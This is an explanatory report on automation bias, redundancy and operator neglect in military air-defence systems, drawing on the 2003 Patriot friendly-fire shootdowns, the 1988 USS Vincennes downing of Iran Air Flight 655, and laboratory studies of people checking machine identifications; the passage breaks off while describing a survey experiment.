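# Automation bias, redundancy and operator neglect in military robotic systems, and how developers and militaries can monitor them

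## What automation bias, redundancy and operator neglect mean in military robots

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It matters in military robotics because armed forces usually put people in charge of weapons and expect them to catch the machines' mistakes. Armed forces also add redundancy, which means extra components or people to do a job if another fails, or to catch its errors. Both protections can fail, sometimes for the same reason. For example, an officer may accept a computer's wrong identification partly because a colleague is also checking it. Operators also fail when they have a warning in front of them and do nothing about it.

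### The machines and the people

A robotic military system is a weapon or vehicle that senses its surroundings and carries out some steps of its task without a person. This includes automated air defence systems, even though they don't look much like robots. One example is the American Patriot, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Russian Uran-9 is an uncrewed, armed ground vehicle with some automated functions. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a close-in gun, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. It finds and tracks targets by radar, and in automatic mode it can fire without an order for each shot. The MQ-9 Reaper drone is a borderline case because its crew keep manual control of targeting (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*).

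The operator is the person who controls, supervises or approves the actions of a military robotic system. The developer is the company or government team that designs, builds and updates it. The interface is the set of screens, switches and alarms at the operator's station. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes it as the operator's means of monitoring the weapon and of overriding it or switching it off. The operator of a distant vehicle also depends on the interface for any sense of the vehicle's surroundings.

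Specialists often separate automation, which follows fixed and predictable rules, from autonomy, which is less predictable. Puscas notes that operators often cannot tell the two apart and may face very similar problems with both. This is a good reason to take accidents with decades-old weapons seriously when judging new ones.

### From detection to firing

Suppose an aircraft flies towards a missile battery. The computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and direction. To classify the object, the computer compares the track with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles and checks whether the object is in a zone where the battery may fire. Many systems also send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft should reply.

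Classification cannot be exact. Developers have to describe a threat as a range of speeds, heights and angles. Bode and Watts explain that if the range is too narrow, the computer fails to classify a missile that flies slightly slower than the range allows as a threat. A range that is too wide also includes friendly aircraft.

If several threats appear at once, the computer ranks them. The decision to fire is then made under rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may use force), and the launcher releases its missile.

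People can enter this sequence at several points. Before any target appears, commanders choose the zones and the operating mode. During the engagement an operator may be able to correct an identity, refuse approval or halt the attack, depending on the mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings of the Patriot with those of Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system, and find them closely matched. The Patriot's are these:

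| Patriot setting | The computer's part | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Presents the track | Judges location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, then labels the track friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the label from the same data | Receives a track with its label attached |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies and ranks the threats | Orders the engagement |
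| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

A human is in the loop when the machine waits for a person's approval before acting, and on the loop when the machine acts unless a person stops it. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In that case, the Patriot launches no missile in its semi-automatic setting but does launch one in its automatic setting.

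Official categories follow roughly the same lines. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an attack. The human is "out of the loop" when a weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention. Usage varies, however. Bode and Watts count an operator who merely approves a target chosen by software as on the loop, because this person is reacting to the machine's choice. They add that under time pressure, the need for approval can become in practice only a brief chance to object. The wording of US policy is also changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

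### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias errors into two types. An error of commission means following wrong machine advice, as when a Patriot operator confirms an engagement after the computer has labelled a friendly jet as a missile. The human decides to fire, and the computer supplies only the mistaken label. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened in some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a ship's crew take no action against an approaching aircraft because the threat display shows no alert.

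Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Accepting one wrong label is a mistake, but it is weak evidence of bias. If a computer labels 98 tracks in 100 correctly and the operator has no other information, accepting every label is sensible, even though two will be wrong. The operator shows bias by giving too little weight to other available information, such as a flight plan or a radio call, or by never checking it. Time pressure makes this worse. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the engineer Mary Cummings on people's tendency to stop searching for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution.

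Algorithm aversion is the reverse of automation bias. It means rejecting machine advice that is right, as when an officer dismisses a correct "friendly" label and orders an attack. Analysts often cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. However, the crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. Correcting one error can worsen the other. For example, training that only tells operators to doubt the computer will make them doubt it even when it is right.

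### Redundancy

UNIDIR illustrates redundancy with a skydiver's reserve parachute. A warship has redundancy in identification if its crew can check an aircraft by IFF, by a data link from another ship and by calling the pilot on the radio. People serve as backups too. UNIDIR reports that participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed the human in the loop as a backup for the machine, and the machine as a backup for human judgment.

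Safety theorists disagree about how much redundancy helps. One school holds that duplication can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. The other, which grew out of the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial disasters, holds that redundancy often causes accidents. UNIDIR leans towards the second view, explaining that each added part can interact with the rest in ways the designers did not foresee, and that the whole system becomes harder for an operator to understand. Aircraft have crashed while their autopilots worked correctly, because the pilots were distracted or had a false picture of what the autopilot was doing.

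Much of the disagreement is about whether the backups are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several backups at once, as when a power fault takes out both a radar and the data link that should replace it. Social shirking has a similar effect among people, with each checker taking less care because others are also checking. Two officers who each assume that the other has verified a track may together check it less carefully than one officer working alone.

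### Neglect, and interventions nobody could have made

A neglectful response is an operator's failure to act on information or an alarm that required action, whether or not the operator is to blame. For example, an operator might see a warning that an armed ground vehicle's radio link is failing and let the vehicle drive on. Automation bias is a wrong judgment of the machine, but a neglectful operator may have formed no judgment of it at all, and may have been tired, busy elsewhere or unsure who had authority to act. The two overlap in some errors of omission. If a lookout reports an incoming aircraft and the crew ignore the report because the computer has raised no alarm, they have both trusted the machine too much and neglected a warning.

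The danger of operator inattention depends on whether the weapon needs human approval to fire. If it does, the operator is "in the loop", and inattention keeps the weapon from firing, which is dangerous when a missile is incoming. An operator "on the loop" supervises a weapon that fires unless stopped, so inattention can let it shoot down an airliner or friendly jet that the computer has misidentified.

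Neither automation bias nor operator neglect is the right term when nobody could have intervened. Bode and Watts cite a reported response time of about six seconds, from detection to engagement in automatic mode, for several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1. In that time an operator would have to notice the track, doubt its label, find a second source of information and reach the control that stops the attack. To distinguish bias, neglect and impossibility, investigators therefore need to establish when the information reached the operator, how long remained before firing, and whether a working stop control existed.

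They also need to look beyond the operator. In 2016 UNIDIR published a list of possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, which it based on a meeting of experts that April. Automation bias appears there beside poor training, poor interface design, cultural biases and users' own improvisation. The list also contains:

- coding errors, poor design, insufficient testing, and systems that no one can fully test or validate
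- hacking, jamming, and spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals
- an enemy who manipulates the weapon's behaviour or uses civilians as shields
- civilian objects that resemble targets, and surroundings or grounds for using force that change after launch
- hidden or unintended interactions, including a "flash war" in which automated systems provoke one another

UNIDIR did not say how often each of these causes occurs, so investigators can use the list to decide where to look but not to rank the causes. The list also gives them reason to look beyond "human error". UNIDIR warns that operators can become scapegoats for machines they could not reasonably understand or control.

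### How one failure leads to another

When a warship's computer has identified aircraft correctly for months, the crew watch it less closely, as Kahn and colleagues say people do under automation bias. A person who only monitors also has too little to do on most days to stay alert, and may have too much to do in a crisis. Bode and Watts report that research at the US Army Research Laboratory found this kind of lost vigilance to be a key factor in the Patriot losses.

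The crew know that a data link and a second officer also cover each track, so skipping a check seems to add little risk. UNIDIR connects this with risk compensation, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to the risk they perceive and so take less care when they have a safeguard. Suppose that the data link starts to lose tracks. The main computer is still right nearly every time, and nobody notices the fault because nobody compares the two pictures. The ship then has one safeguard fewer than its crew believe, and they may find out only when the main computer makes a mistake.

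The evidence for this chain is uneven. Accident reviews support the claim that operators lose vigilance. UNIDIR's claim that a backup encourages carelessness relies on general theory and on automation accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. The last step, in which a lapse hides a broken backup, is an inference from how checking works. Accident records are a poor way to test it, because they seldom include skipped checks that did no harm. A better method is a seeded test, in which a supervisor inserts a known error or a simulated threat into an operator's work and records whether the operator catches it.

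### Why the evidence comes mostly from air defence

Militaries automated air defence early because they had little time to stop incoming attacks. After anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, naval planners worried that existing defences reacted too slowly, and by about 1980 several countries had close-in weapons with automatic modes. The US Department of Defense later issued a directive, since revised, that specifically allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed bases and platforms against sudden or massed attacks, but did not let them select people as targets.

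Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: eleven close-in weapons, eleven systems that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded what each system automates and, where they could, its response time and how many targets it can handle at once. The Russian S-400, for instance, reportedly responds in nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets. They conclude that successive modest upgrades have left operators with a role that is very small but extremely hard to perform. The catalogue draws on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts call its entries indicative. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so the listing of an automatic mode doesn't prove that crews use it.

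Air defence has also had accidents serious enough to force inquiries, especially the shooting down of airliners, and those inquiries give unusually detailed accounts of what operators saw and did. Bode and Watts chose prominent disasters, all wrongful shootdowns, so their sample is skewed and cannot show how often supervision fails or how often crews quietly stop a bad engagement. A ground robot among buildings and civilians may fail in different ways.

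Whether the supervision of these weapons is adequate is itself in dispute. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, has judged that Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control: they work within tight limits, they fire at munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. Bode and Watts reply that an override means little to someone who cannot tell when to use it. They set three conditions for meaningful control, on top of the ability to abort an attack:

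1. The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. The operator understands the situation around the weapon well enough to judge a target.
3. The operator is able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decision instead of simply trusting it.

The conditions are demanding, and Bode and Watts concede that even rigorous training will not guarantee that they are met. They want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's own output, so that scrutiny is possible. This redundancy helps only if the second source does not share the first one's faults and the operator has time to consult it, which is probably not the case with a six-second response time.

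## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 compared with the USS Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to question their computer's identification of a target, but still shot down a British Tornado bomber. Eleven days later, Patriot units destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. In both cases, soldiers accepted an incorrect identification from an automated weapon. Analysts often contrast these losses with the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the ship's captain, not an automated system, decided to fire.

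### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was flying back to its base in Kuwait behind another Tornado. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the Patriot battery itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings on what followed. The soldiers were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The soldiers launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. Both men aboard died, and the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry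 Main and David Rhys Williams.

The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a bomber coming in to land also met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF query should have corrected the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, worked, but its crew did not have the codes loaded for Mode 1, which is unencrypted. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. It also listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests. If the failed power supply served the whole IFF set, a common-cause failure would have kept the aircraft from answering in either mode.

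Several people had checked the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft reported no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but their position could not prove that the IFF was transmitting. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a controller query every aircraft after take-off and confirm the reply. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

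The soldiers had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. Planners might also have chosen a different return route if they had considered where the Patriots were.

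Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody. That seems fair, because the soldiers had the computer's label, an unanswered query and almost no contrary evidence. Their decision is weak evidence that they were personally biased, and stronger evidence that the Army had built too much reliance on the computer into its training and rules.

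According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, the inquiry also faced a 12-month delay, partly because British investigators had trouble getting American technical data in a format their systems could use.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents.

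On 2 April 2003 a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the ballistic missile, detected an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

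If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot at that moment. The only human action the standby rule required was readying a launcher, and the tactical director either did not know or did not remember that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The rule therefore put a human in the loop only if that person kept the batteries' mode in mind.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A battery mistook the plane itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated the plane's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command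 centre ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's public summary gave no details.

The two accounts differ on whether the track came from a real aircraft or a phantom, and on whether the command centre meant to fire. A lawsuit by White's widow against Raytheon, the developer of Patriot, produced a little more evidence. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) refers to the Army's conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance, which fits Hawley's version better. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case because the Secretary of the Army had claimed the technical details and the rules of engagement as state secrets, and the judge saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without them.

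Raytheon's lawyers had listed several chances to avoid the accident:

- The tactical director apparently did not call up further data on the track before the launch.
- Nobody sent a hold-fire order, which could have destroyed the interceptor in flight.
- An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a long-range surveillance radar, was correctly tracking the jet as friendly, but the military had not integrated Patriot with it.
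- White may not have switched on his IFF.

Raytheon made these arguments as a defendant, and the court made no finding on them. However, Raytheon cited a letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region in support of all four.

Central Command's summary also illustrates how a second checker can make a mistake worse. If the same interference or classification rules misled both batteries, the second report increased confidence while adding hardly any information. Raytheon claimed that the Army had deployed the batteries in a novel and untried configuration, which would make a shared fault more plausible. The AWACS was a more independent source, but its air picture apparently did not reach the people who needed it.

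Investigators also disagreed about blame. Central Command's spokeswoman said nobody would face discipline. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. He thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, but dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,600.

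The ratio of 41,000 friendly flights to nine missiles greatly reduces the chance that an alarm is right. If the computer recognises all nine missiles and mislabels a small fraction *f* of friendly flights as missiles, the chance that any given alarm is right is 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*). The last column below shows this chance for the same computer in a war with as many missiles as friendly flights.

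| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Chance that an alarm is right | Same chance with equal numbers of missiles and flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% | 99.99% |

These error rates are illustrative because Patriot's real ones are secret. The calculation also understates how often the computer could make a mistake, because it treats each flight as a single chance of error. Some 60 Patriot units could each track the same aircraft, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

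Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about four in five engagements were against real missiles. The alarms were probably less reliable than that, because some false ones led to no launch. An embedded reporter, whose account is in the AI Incident Database, described spurious missile tracks in 2003 and a Raytheon technician running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" The alarm that preceded the Tornado shootdown was for an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board's public summary counts no attack of that kind. If Iraq fired none, every such alarm in the war was false, however good the software was.

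The Army could therefore have misled its crews about how far to trust an alarm, even if it truthfully told them that Patriot was extremely accurate. The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. A crew that had practised mostly on missile raids would have learned that alarms were nearly always right.

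A crew may still have good reason to heed an alarm that has an 18% chance of being right, because a missile could kill them and the people they are protecting. But such low odds make a quick, independent check much more valuable. IFF was supposed to provide that check, but the board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board remained puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving Patriot operators more control.

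### What the Army changed, and why Hawley had doubts

Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little friendly traffic to misidentify, and commanders would have tolerated far more risk in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode.

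The Army abandoned this caution during the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots began to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too fast for people to control each step. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, stray signals from AWACS aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars caused false targets that year. Patriot units responded by switching from automatic to manual firing, which gave the decision back to operators, and engineers altered the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars. The Army had therefore encountered false tracks from stray signals twelve years before the F/A-18 loss. But Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

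After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such an approval. In practice the order took Patriot out of the war, and by luck there were no more missiles to stop. The Army later made more lasting changes:

- It accepted that the system is not always right.
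- It added oversight to engagement decisions.
- It included incidents like those of 2003 in its training.
- It taught trainees how to query the system to test a classification.

Hawley thought these changes were real but too small. The Army had added material to old courses without making them substantially longer. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. During tests of Patriot software upgrades, mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening, especially when events departed from the script.

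Hawley's deeper objection was that more training may not cure lost vigilance or prepare people to take over suddenly from a machine. A general had described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for it would look like. He also blamed the way the Pentagon buys weapons, since crews don't seriously try out a design until it is almost too late to change it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made a related argument about military software.

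Hawley accepts automation, since a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He warns that operators can trust the computer too little as well as too much, and he wants crews to practice at length on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust it.

His account calls for some caution, because he gives no figures for the mistakes in later tests and was defending his own earlier advice. He had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of using Patriot in automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But the 1992 version was unpublished, and the published report dates from 2005, after the shootdowns. His account of the training is better supported, because the RAF board and the Defense Science Board separately made the same criticism.

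### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes and found that they differed greatly in the last minute. Most times in this table are approximate, and distances are in nautical miles.

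| Time (GMT) | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet; track number 4131 | Began to follow the track |
| 06:50 | One brief military IFF reply, on a separate console | Announced an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Aircraft at 28 miles | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
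| 06:52 | Aircraft climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain held fire at 20 miles; warnings continued |
| 06:53:45 | Aircraft at about 15 miles, still climbing | Soon afterwards, began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Aircraft above 13,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missiles hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | |

All 290 people aboard died. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

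The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's reply. To send an IFF query, an operator set a "range gate" on an area using a console. The gate did not follow a moving target, so the operator had to shift it by hand. It was still set on Bandar Abbas when the console registered a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Crist thought it plausible that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The Mode II reply never appeared again. The ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code that the control tower had given the airliner.

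A petty officer reported the wrong altitude to his superiors over the ship's internal circuit. He said that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and he was eventually shouting. Crist found that the petty officer's own console must have been showing a steady climb. The captain's senior adviser on air defence had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without checking them. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. The large screens he and his main assistants used showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time.

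Some later accounts blame a change of track number. According to them, the computer gave the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so a sailor who asked about the old number would have received a falling altitude. This would make the report an honest mistake. However, neither Crist nor Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentions a change of number in his review of the investigation, so it is best treated as a possible cause. The range gate is a better documented example of the same weakness, since it allowed a crew to attach one aircraft's data to another.

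### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, in which Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew reported a descending military one. They are right about the climb, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe's review, the system was never meant to identify the type of an aircraft, and people had to make that judgment. The track was first labeled "unidentified assumed hostile". Local instructions, which Crist later ordered corrected, required crews to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The crew then changed the track's label to F-14.

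Algorithm aversion is a poor description even of the altitude error, because it would mean that somebody saw the correct figure and did not believe it. Crist and Crowe describe nobody doing this. Crist concluded that the petty officer could not have been reading from his display. The air-defence adviser said he knew the people reporting to him and had "no reason to doubt them". He relied on colleagues and left an accurate display unchecked, which is closer to neglect. The crew did put great weight on a single IFF reply from a console. If any part of the case resembles automation bias, this does, though the crew also had recent intelligence about F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

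Poor displays explain the captain's mistake better than his subordinates' mistakes. Rogers would have had to turn away from a gun battle to find the altitude on another screen. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that engineers separate crucial information from the rest. But the petty officer and the adviser had the altitude on their consoles. The display may have made the trend hard to notice, since a single altitude figure does not show whether an aircraft is rising or falling, but it did not show that the aircraft was descending.

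Stress explains part of this gap. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots, one of its guns had fouled, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. A psychiatrist and a physiologist assessed the crew for the investigation. Crist adopted the idea of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously discard data that do not fit. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had measured the crew's stress during the engagement, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, when everyone already knew about the error. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently.

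Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the post beside him and given that officer's old job to a less qualified one. Crist thought this removed a double check on reports from the consoles, although he considered the captain's decision sound.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought the correct altitude was unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered several warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crowe's argument should have made the Navy examine its rules more closely. If a climbing airliner on a scheduled flight still counted as a threat, a better altitude display would not have been enough to protect it. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado under a similar rule, which treated silence as evidence that an aircraft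 was hostile. An aircraft may also fail to respond because its IFF set is broken or its pilots are not listening to the warning frequency.

The investigation is limited because the American military was examining itself. Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran, and the investigators had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. The data tapes are better evidence than either side's opinions, but they record what the consoles displayed and which buttons people pressed, not where anyone was looking.

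Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* captured the 1988 argument over whether men or machines were at fault. The Pentagon's response addressed both, though no one was disciplined. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays.

### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use these accidents to compare the Army and the Navy. Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same settings, so differences in how people use them should come mainly from doctrine and training. The Army favoured automation. Its official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described its training as rote drill. The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified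 sailors help identify a track, and they can do the work manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's choices can build in a bias for or against automation, and that neither approach prevents every accident.

The second conclusion needs very little evidence. One serious accident under each approach is enough to show that neither is safe in every case.

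The claim that the organisations' choices shaped the accidents is harder to support. The evidence about the Army is direct, because the RAF board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all connect its training with the soldiers' behaviour. The evidence about the Navy is thinner. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual's warning that IFF equipment may malfunction, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes, and may reflect lessons from it. Despite this scepticism about the equipment, the manual also instructs sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact is an enemy, which would not have protected an airliner that sent no reply.

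The accidents also differ in too many other ways to show that Army and Navy culture caused the different errors. The Vincennes was in a gun battle at sea, close to an enemy airfield. Fifteen years later, the Patriots were watching for missiles over land, among thousands of friendly flights. The cases are also all well-known disasters, like those of Bode and Watts, so two services with identical error rates could still have produced them.

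The comparison therefore can't show which approach is safer, or how much training adds to the safety of either. A fair test would give many Patriot and Aegis crews the same simulated tracks under the same time pressure, with some of the computer's labels wrong and others right but surprising. Researchers would then count how often each service's crews accepted the wrong labels and how often they overruled the right ones.

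## Experiments on people who check a machine's target identification

Accident records seldom include the machine errors that operators caught. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine will be wrong, so they can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. Most participants have been students or members of the public, and none was operating a real weapon.

### Early work in a simulated cockpit

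The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an early experiment of this kind in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates did a computer task that resembled flying an airliner. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

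Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were errors of omission, and the aided students also made errors of commission. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

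The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The aided group gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid failed. That tradeoff is worthwhile if all errors are equally serious, but not if one of the twelve events involves a friendly aircraft.

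The students who used the aid seem to have stopped watching the gauges because it made watching feel unnecessary. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain their errors, since they guessed that it was about 82% reliable and it was actually 94% reliable. In Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka said that people like to take shortcuts and make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer. If this is right, a warning that the machine can err will not do much by itself, because these students had already received one.

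Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Asking operators how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for watching them use it.

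### Aircraft identification by 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

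Participants first completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

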